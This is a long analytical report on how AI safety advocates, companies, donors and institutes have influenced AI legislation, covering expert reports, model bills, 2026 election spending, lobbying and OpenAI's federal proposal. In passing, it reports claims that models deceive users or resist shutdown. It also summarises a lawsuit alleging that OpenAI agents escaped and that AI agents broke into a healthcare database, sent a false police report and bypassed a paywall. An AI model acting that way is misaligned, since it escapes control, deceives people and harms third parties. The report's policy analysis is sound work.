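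The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. That comparison can help legislators judge how quickly a threshold or a testing rule could become outdated. It doesn't show how much real damage the models would cause, because tests usually lack the active defenders of a real network.

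The choice of tests also influences the debate. An institute that measures cyberattacks and loss of control will give legislators numbers on those dangers but none on biased hiring software. When the British government renamed its institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics who prioritise present harms have good reason to care about such decisions, even if every published result is accurate.

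Voluntary access is a further weakness because a developer can restrict what testers see, and an institute that depends on the developer's cooperation may be reluctant to criticise it. Even good evidence doesn't guarantee a law. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to legislate on the most powerful models, then postponed the bill.

### Expert reports and testimony

Experts can also advise a government without joining it. At the November 2023 summit, governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The British institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

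The International AI Safety Report reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the safeguards work. It doesn't recommend particular laws, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept it but leaves legislators to decide what follows from the evidence. Contributors also help define the subject by choosing which risks to cover. An official who sees a section on loss of control can infer that the contributors consider the risk serious enough to study, even if they disagree about its probability.

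Other commissioned reports do make recommendations, but lawmakers have followed only some of them. The US State Department paid the small firm Gladstone AI for a 2024 report that urged Congress to outlaw training AI models with more than a certain amount of compute, which Congress has not done. In California, Senator Wiener amended SB 53 to follow the report from Governor Newsom's experts. Who asked for the advice probably explains part of the difference, since Newsom could veto SB 53.

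Testimony works more quickly. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing for powerful models before a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Dario Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July, and in September the two senators published an outline for a law that included licensing. By October, Politico had found the former OpenAI employee in Blumenthal's office. The order of events suggests that the testimony plausibly mattered, but Blumenthal could also have got the idea of licensing from a private meeting or his own staff.

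### Tracing advice into a text

To show that a placement changed a bill, an investigator would need a draft from before the fellow worked on the bill, the fellow's proposed wording, and a later draft that adopted that wording. The investigator would also need to rule out other sources of the wording, for example through a colleague's account that the office had planned something different. Outsiders can rarely get such records from Congress, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover it.

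The closest known case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia and China. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation, but the office didn't respond.

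This shows that the fellow had a chance to influence the bill, but not that the fellow did. Horizon's own profiles are slightly stronger evidence that fellows work on export controls. One describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and another fellow studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Many national security conservatives wanted tighter controls anyway, so Banks may not have needed persuading.

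Advisers sometimes claim to have influenced policy. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation and a former member of Horizon's advisory board, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of that month. Matheny was well placed to know, but he had a reason to emphasise RAND's success, and the word "informed" doesn't show which provisions, if any, RAND influenced.

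The experts' influence on SB 53 is much easier to trace, because both their recommendations and the successive versions of the bill are public. Their influence was limited, since legislators dropped the protection for contractors that the experts had wanted.

Horizon's matching process would allow a better test of placements than searching for individual clauses. Most fellows receive several offers, so some offices that want a fellow don't get one. A researcher could compare the AI bills and amendments from offices that fellows chose with those from offices they turned down. Both groups would have wanted technical help, though fellows may prefer offices that already have more influence.

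## Briefings, model bills, campaigns and elections

Unlike fellows, most advocates work outside government, where they can ask openly for the laws they want but first have to get a legislator's attention. They brief legislators, draft bills, help a bill's author pass it, spend money on elections and sometimes go to court.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It started briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. One staff member had given more than 70 briefings by May 2025 and more than 140 by early 2026. By February 2026, over 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported the group's campaign statement.

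The statement begins by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders who want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. ControlAI showed it to some MPs and parliamentary staff, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but the group kept the word. The staff member concluded that advocates should ask how many people gave a piece of feedback, and should require far more feedback before changing a central message than before changing a detail.

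ControlAI's meetings with MPs were slow to arrange at first. An MP may have only two to five staff, who deal with everything from local bus services to national legislation. ControlAI expected the work to get easier once enough MPs knew about the issue and started telling each other. One reader of the group's account pointed out that constituents get meetings more easily than strangers do.

Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users or resist being shut down, and that experts don't know how to prevent this behavior. One interrupted a ControlAI staff member's explanation to ask what a single legislator could do. In later meetings, the staff member brought up practical steps sooner. As members came to understand the problem, ControlAI moved on to the case for a ban. Some supporters have since spoken about superintelligence in House of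 Lords debates.

The staff member had expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently, but personal background, such as a computer science degree or an interest in environmental treaties, affected meetings more than party did. ControlAI gave everyone the same message, partly because members would notice if it didn't.

The 100 supporters disprove the prediction that nobody would sign. They are weaker evidence that briefings change minds, because legislators who accept a meeting about AI may already be worried. They are also a small minority of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses at Westminster, and signing does not commit them to vote for a particular bill.

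### A model bill from the Center for AI Policy

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Outside groups write model bills in the hope that a legislator will introduce them. This one would have created a new federal agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Initial test | Main duties |
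|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations | Register the training plan and test monthly; stop training and report if the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | Capabilities that could pose major security risks, or that are near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment |
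| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Deployment rules for the agency to write within 30 months |

The lowest threshold was strict even for 2024. Meta released Llama 3 70B, a medium-sized open model, the same month. By the usual estimate, its training took

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

or more than six times the threshold. Mowshowitz, who read the bill section by section, thought the number should have been higher.

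A panel of three randomly chosen "AI judges" would have decided each permit application within 60 days. A company that applied for its four permits one after another could therefore have waited 240 days, even without an appeal. Systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection would have had a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz worried about including image generators on that list, because he thought the exemption should depend on what a system could do rather than on its stated use.

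He objected mainly to how the judges would decide. They would score an application on criteria that included the company's reputation, and the bill set no passing mark. A company could spend heavily on preparing a model without knowing whether it would get a permit, and officials could turn down a company they disliked. But he also saw that fixed rules would let a careless company comply on paper. He thought the appeals process was backwards, because it gave companies several chances to overturn a refusal even though approving a dangerous model would be the worse mistake.

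The bill directed officials to weigh the benefits of open models fairly, which Mowshowitz found evasive. By his count, an open model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, because its developer cannot control downloaded copies. He concluded that any serious version of the bill would have to make high-concern open models illegal.

Developers would have faced strict liability for harm, so they could have owed damages even if they had not been careless. Anyone who trained a model after the agency refused a permit could have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years, but using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would have been only a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz noticed that this gave people a reason not to apply. The president could also have declared an emergency of up to a year, during which the government could seize model weights or halt AI development altogether.

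Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's permission before speaking or publishing. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to a clause that called for courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the law so that it still reduced risk as far as possible. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but later decided it was sensible. Mittelsteadt's view was legally sounder, because American courts often interpret a statute narrowly to save it but generally refuse to rewrite one.

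Overall, Mowshowitz judged the bill forceful, flawed and thoughtful. He strongly agreed with seven of its eleven core ideas, including permits for dangerous models and protection for whistleblowers. He was less sure about giving a new agency so much discretion. No member of Congress introduced the bill, but it gave people specific clauses to argue about, which a list of principles would not have done.

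### CAIP's closure and the case for more advocacy

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years its staff had held more than 406 meetings with congressional staffers and run eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. Congressional offices had accepted its edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. A former staff member wrote afterwards that nobody really knew how much difference the group had made, since it had mostly been building relationships to use later.

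The same former staffer blamed both CAIP and its funders. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early amid disagreements about direction. Several people who knew the funders said these failings mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy, and the staffer came to give the failings more weight.

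Still, the former staffer thought funders set too high a standard for advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, had estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The former staffer thought five to one was more realistic, and that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Green-Lowe also estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. That is too little time to absorb a technical paper, so someone has to turn the research into a request that an office can act on. ControlAI's staff member agreed that advocacy needed more money but cared less about the exact ratio.

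Funders had reason to be cautious about campaigns, because a bad one can make an issue partisan or lead to a flawed law that is hard to remove, while a bad research paper wastes money. CAIP's own bill also suggests a need for research. It left the definition of its most dangerous tier blank and required officials to judge whether a system was "robustly aligned" when nobody had a reliable test for that. Even if the bill had passed, advocates might still not have known what to put in the regulations.

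The ratio matters most when there are good proposals that no legislator has heard of, which fairly described Washington in 2024. By 2026, several detailed bills were before Congress, and advocacy had far more funding, much of it for elections.

### Sponsoring a bill

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes the bill or helps to develop it. The sponsor brings an idea or a rough draft, and the legislature's lawyers turn it into statutory language. The sponsor then writes fact sheets, collects letters of support, testifies at hearings and tells the author which amendments would damage the bill most. The author makes the final decision and can accept an amendment the sponsor dislikes.

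SB 1047's three sponsors had different strengths and interests. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund knew the technical arguments about catastrophic risk. Encode Justice had started as a student organisation and could mobilise young people. Economic Security California Action was interested in CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have set up for researchers and startups. The cluster gave people who cared little about catastrophic risk a reason to support the bill.

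Sponsors can also apply what they learn from one bill to the next. Nathan Calvin worked on SB 1047 for the Action Fund, then moved to Encode, which sponsored SB 53. This experience is valuable in a legislature where fatal amendments often come in the last few weeks.

A bill's official analysis names its sponsors, so opponents know whom to target. During the campaign for SB 1047, critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had helped found Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and might profit from the law. He gave up his stake. In October 2025 Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for, among other things, his private messages with California legislators. OpenAI said it was trying to understand why Encode had supported Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company. A small nonprofit must spend time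 and money answering such a demand.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts to influence an election, provided it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. In August 2025, investors and an OpenAI executive launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

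Brad Carson's Public First network formed a few months later to oppose it. The network's central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit that can campaign on policy and is tied to three super PACs. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At most a quarter of that came from Anthropic, which then doubled its contribution to $40 million.

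Anthropic (2026) says its money is for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction has limited practical effect, because if Anthropic pays for the network's policy campaigns, the network can spend other donors' money on elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports from federal records that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

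The side that wants regulation outspent the industry side in federal races. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts $44.4 million against $27.9 million by 6 November. The larger sum includes spending by two groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, that attack candidates friendly to the AI industry and draw support from unions, tech workers and Democratic donors.

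Those totals cover only spending for or against federal candidates. In August, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described Leading the Future as a $140 million network, but its final total was just over $20 million. State races account for some of the difference, but a network's announced size is still a poor guide to how much it will spend on congressional elections.

#### One primary in New York

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for Congress in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

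Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had singled out, but the winner held similar views. Other legislators may still have taken the defeat as a warning that writing an AI law could hurt them politically.

Calvin argued that the attack had backfired. He told Axios, for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and had come within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did make Bores famous, but so did $15 million of support, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed to his rise.

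#### The general election

Both networks could claim excellent records in the primaries. CNBC reported at one point that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two still to face voters, and that Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's. These records mean little if a group picks safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that advertised a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

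The AI networks became cautious after June. A week before the general election, Sledge calculated that the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

| Group | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost the three competitive races in which it backed Republicans; won safe seats and one Florida race with a Democrat |
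| Public First | Binding safeguards, with support from both parties | Its four main Democrats won; four of its five main Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Defeat candidates friendly to the AI industry | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks. Gage counts eleven targets, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so there were ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

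Party also explains most of the other results. Gage names twelve candidates backed by the two main networks, besides Scott Wiener, who won a San Francisco seat that any Democrat would have held. Every Democrat among the twelve won, and every Republican lost except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the industry's Democrat beat the safety network's Republican.

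Voters in the US midterms were not deciding mainly on catastrophic risk from AI. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but more people named other issues, such as the cost of living. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use or noise without having a view on safety frameworks. Researchers cited by the Arizona Capitol Times said most of the AI groups' own advertisements didn't discuss AI.

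The results show that a large campaign fund doesn't guarantee victory in a close race, which makes it less effective as a threat. White makes this argument about crypto, whose influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of its money. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it will be back in 2028.

Of the election results, Wiener's may have the most direct effect on legislation. He wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and will join the House in January 2027. Public First supported him, but he was already well known in San Francisco, which he had represented in the state Senate for almost a decade.

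### Lobbying by companies and nonprofits

Organisations that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports on what they spend. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, the latest full year. For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, reported more than $26 million for 2025.

Safety nonprofits work within tighter limits. An American charity that chooses the tax code's spending test may use 20% of its first $500,000 for lobbying, and a declining share of the rest. With a budget of $2 million, it could spend

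$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000.

A charity can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. An action fund has no such limit, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible, and many foundations cannot easily support it. Small donors are therefore more useful to action funds than to research groups, as CAIP's former staffer pointed out when asking readers to give.

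Federal lobbying reports also leave out much of what either side does to influence policy. They don't cover advertisements that urge the public to contact Congress. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is about thirteen times what it reported spending on its own federal lobbying in 2025. The reports name bills and the bodies lobbyists contacted, but not the wording the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic's filings, for example, show that it lobbied on AI legislation, but not what was in the draft bill it was circulating in Congress.

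### Taking the developers to court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI. At the time, another part of the safety community was campaigning with Anthropic's money.

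Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. It then alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. It also quotes the companies' warnings. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

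The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court can order a company to stop such a practice, but it cannot award damages. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time and other resources to counter the practice. This probably makes it easier for nonprofits to bring such cases.

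To prove that a practice is unlawful, the plaintiffs have to identify another law that it breaks. That may be possible for the break-ins, because computer crime is already illegal, although the companies will argue that they never intended them. It is much harder for AI self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence, two of the practices that Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists from the complaint. No California statute clearly forbids either. SB 27 would restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, and the companies can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if that work were already illegal.

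The plaintiffs could still argue that these practices are unfair, which is a broader and vaguer standard. But California judges may decline to use the law to settle complex policy questions that they think belong to the legislature. Even a judge who accepted the evidence about the break-ins might order better containment of AI agents and let development continue.

Using the executives' warnings to show that the companies knew about the danger could also give company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements, and advocates rely on companies being frank about risk. Securities law limits how much a listed company can withhold, since it must tell investors about material risks, but it doesn't require an executive to give a probability of disaster in an interview.

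No defendant had responded to the suit by 13 November. The companies will probably try to have it dismissed. If they fail, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They might then learn more about the companies' safety work than SB 53 requires the companies to publish, even if the judge never orders a halt.

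## What is known about influence, and whose interests it serves

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for federal AI law that included a yearly outside audit of large developers. Two days later Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which also included audits. Two days was too short to copy one text from the other, though the people who wrote them may have talked beforehand. The Illinois House had already passed a bill with a yearly audit, AVERI exists to promote such audits, and Trahan had named them as a point of bipartisan agreement. Many advocates and others who asked for audits that spring could truthfully say that the draft contained what they had asked for.

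Meetings are no better as evidence of influence, because an office may accept a briefing out of politeness or because the legislator already agrees. CAIP counted more than 406 meetings and closed without knowing what difference they had made.

Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate this influence. An advocacy group needs its funders to believe that its work matters, while opponents of a bill want legislators to think that a small, rich network is behind it.

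Political scientists who study regulatory capture face the same problem. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter's argument that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator. It also describes Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Even an official document that cites an advocate is therefore weak evidence that the advocate changed anything.

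Some influence is still easy to document, usually because somebody published successive drafts.

| Kind of influence | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Experts drafting the text themselves | Safety researchers chaired groups that wrote the EU Code of Practice | Well documented |
| A public proposal becoming law | METR's 2023 description of safety policies, later company policies, and SB 53 | Well documented, but companies share the credit |
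| A company's requests changing a bill | Anthropic's July 2024 letter and the August amendments to SB 1047 | Well documented |
| Fellows shaping bills | Fellows worked in offices that were writing AI legislation | Plausible; no public draft contains a fellow's traceable wording |
| Briefings and testimony changing minds | Legislators' later statements and the order of events | Plausible |
| Election spending changing laws | Mixed results in 2026, mostly explained by party | Weak |
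| Donors dictating positions to fellows | No public instruction or account of one | Lacking |

### What researchers have measured

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider, as a way for industry to capture American AI policy. Thirteen named advocacy, and ten influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The opinions of such a small group help identify channels of influence but can't show how much each one matters.

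Tran and colleagues looked more narrowly at the evidence that people give to federal agencies. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 agency proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing very short submissions, mass campaigns and supplementary files left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations from each one. In a test set, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations that the researchers had marked by hand, depending on the format.

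After adjusting for comment length, the researchers found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. All groups cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, by overwhelming regulators with technical material.

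The word "alone" matters because a company that can brief an official in person has less need to fill a public comment with footnotes, and earlier research by Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. The study also treats civil society as one category, so its results don't separate safety nonprofits from civil rights groups. And the main frontier AI laws came from legislatures, which don't have to collect and answer comments in this way.

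The closest study of the safety community is a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which examined the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes the study and mentions the outsized policy influence of a fairly small group. According to that summary, close personal networks and shared jargon give the community influence, but its reliance on trust and reputation could lead to a "monoculture" in which members share the same blind spots. An ethnography can show how a group comes to agree, but it can't establish that a legislator would have voted differently without that group.

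*Epistemic Norms* proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders can challenge the community's claims. The public bill readings described earlier already allow some of this, since anyone could check Greenblatt's reading of SB 1047 against the text. Outsiders have no similar way to check what advocates tell senators in private meetings.

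### Do safety rules protect the largest laboratories?

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. On this view, large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that only they can afford to follow.

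The accusation has a credible basis in theory. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies they oversee. Officials who know they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the dominant firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that this can happen without corruption. It also warns that other groups besides AI companies would try to capture a central regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all use one to protect their work from automation.

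Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is

$2 million ÷ $500 million = 0.4% of revenue.

For one with $47 billion, it is about 0.004%, roughly a hundredth of the burden. The state laws spare startups by applying their main duties only to companies above $500 million, but a company just over that line would still pay proportionally far more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

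The best evidence against the claim that strict rules protect the leading companies is that OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047. The large developers have been friendlier to lighter laws like SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed federal rules that would displace state ones. This pattern fits an industry that wants cheap, uniform rules much better than one that wants expensive rules to keep competitors out. Pushing for such cheap, uniform rules is also the kind of capture that most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

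The objection is stronger for open models. Mistral, responding to a critical report on companies' safety practices, said the report's approach penalised open-source work. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also a risk. A revenue threshold doesn't solve this problem, because a rule designed for models that run on the developer's own servers can burden companies that release open models, whatever their size. Mistral has an obvious interest in this argument, as do the companies whose models are closed.

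### How OpenAI would regulate itself

OpenAI's June proposal is the best place to examine a company's influence on its own regulation, because the text is public. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, went through the proposal clause by clause. Khan asked what Congress would need to make it work, and set aside why OpenAI had written it.

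OpenAI wants Congress to copy the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". The company calls this "reverse federalism". Under the federal law, developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect their model weights and hire auditors every year. States could still make rules on subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

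OpenAI also wants the government to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise to do so. CAISI would test a model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. This goes further than SB 53, which gives no agency the right to test models.

But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Suppose CAISI had 30 days for each evaluation and enough staff for two models a month. If four companies submitted models on the same day, two of them could reach the public before CAISI had finished testing them. Khan points out that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting a deadline, since an understaffed agency could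 otherwise hold up a product indefinitely, and Khan accepts that there is value in not letting a single official censor a release. She suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, which would give CAISI more time to finish testing without letting it delay a release indefinitely.

Her main worry is that state rules could disappear before the federal ones work. Congress can preempt state law in a sentence, but the tests, definitions and trained auditors will take years. OpenAI partly anticipated this by writing that Congress should preempt state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That could mean after the president signs the law or after CAISI can do its job, which might be several years later. Congress could avoid the problem by delaying preemption until the evaluations were running.

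Khan thinks the most lasting influence comes from shaping how AI systems are measured. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out how to measure recursive self-improvement together with the developers, who would also supply much of the data. A benchmark might, for example, count only research that an AI system completes with no human involvement. A system that did nine tenths of the work while a researcher nominally supervised it would then score close to zero, and the law would treat it as harmless, even though no legislator would have voted for that result. Khan doesn't want to exclude the companies, because they have much of the expertise, but she thinks CAISI should publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision on the wording.

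She also questions the private auditors. Such schemes make sense when a government has too many products to check itself, as with the cloud services it buys. With only about five frontier developers, she thinks government staff could do the assessments faster and more independently than firms that the developers pay. Daniel King argues nearly the opposite, in favor of competing private evaluators. Her approach would require CAISI to hire from the laboratories, and she notes that OpenAI's proposal contains no recusal rules or waiting periods for people who move between CAISI and the laboratories.

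The proposal would also let each company decide what to remove from its published reports. The yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether its redactions were justified. Khan proposes requiring companies to file an unredacted copy with the regulator.

None of this shows that OpenAI wrote the proposal in bad faith. The proposal called for binding duties and for liability without "blanket" protection from lawsuits. But it worked out preemption far more fully than liability, which it covers in one principle with no standard of care. Khan thinks a ready-made plan is tempting to a Congress in a hurry, and that legislators need enough expertise of their own to do more than approve it.

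### Does talk of catastrophe displace present harms?

Khan calls OpenAI's definition of safety the most consequential choice in the proposal. The definition covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. She considers this scope defensible, because it includes the worst outcomes, but also convenient for a company that sells products to millions of people.

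Critics have long made a broader version of this complaint about the safety community. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The objection relies on more steps than it seems to, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates them. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws attention away from current harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it isn't clear why investment would stop anyone from dealing with biased software.

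The best direct test so far, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), is a study of public opinion based on three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading the headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about catastrophic risk without reducing their concern about present harms.

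The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a committee has limited time for hearings and can't attend to two problems at once as easily as a person can. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of campaigning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

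The evidence on institutions is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped covering bias when the government renamed it, a clear case of one set of risks getting an institution's attention and another losing it. The EU postponed its high-risk rules while keeping its systemic-risk duties, but late technical standards and business pressure explain that delay better than anything safety advocates did. In the United States, few state AI bills in 2025 concerned catastrophic risk. The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, the subject of *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), included one on election deepfakes.

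Industry may deserve more of the blame than advocates. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that policy neglects addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, connects current priorities with corporate initiatives and technical research. A company can support rules on rare disasters while opposing rules on its everyday products. Safety advocates who accept its support on those terms may help it oppose the product rules, even if they have nothing against them.

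### Do a few donors set the agenda?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing extinction as a moral priority, has heavily influenced the direction of the AI safety field. The field's main donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, are close to that movement.

Groups with the same funders disagree openly and often oppose the laboratories. This is good evidence against central control but weaker evidence against agenda-setting, because a donor can shape a debate without telling anyone what to say. CAIP, for example, had to close when major funders declined to support it. Their reasons were unrelated to its model bill, but Congress still lost an advocate for one of the strictest proposals because of a few people's decision.

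A researcher could test this by comparing the positions of groups that narrowly won a grant with those of groups that narrowly missed one over several years. If the funded groups moved towards the donor's positions, that would suggest pressure. If they kept their positions and grew, the donor's influence would lie in choosing whom to fund. The study would need records that funders hold.

The donors' ties to the laboratories are well documented. Open Philanthropy gave a grant to OpenAI, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic is now a major donor too, through its support for Public First Action. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accused the company's leaders of playing down their connections to effective altruism. One commenter sympathised with people who avoid the effective altruist label but warned that the movement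 will lose support if those who take its money and recruits never acknowledge the benefit.

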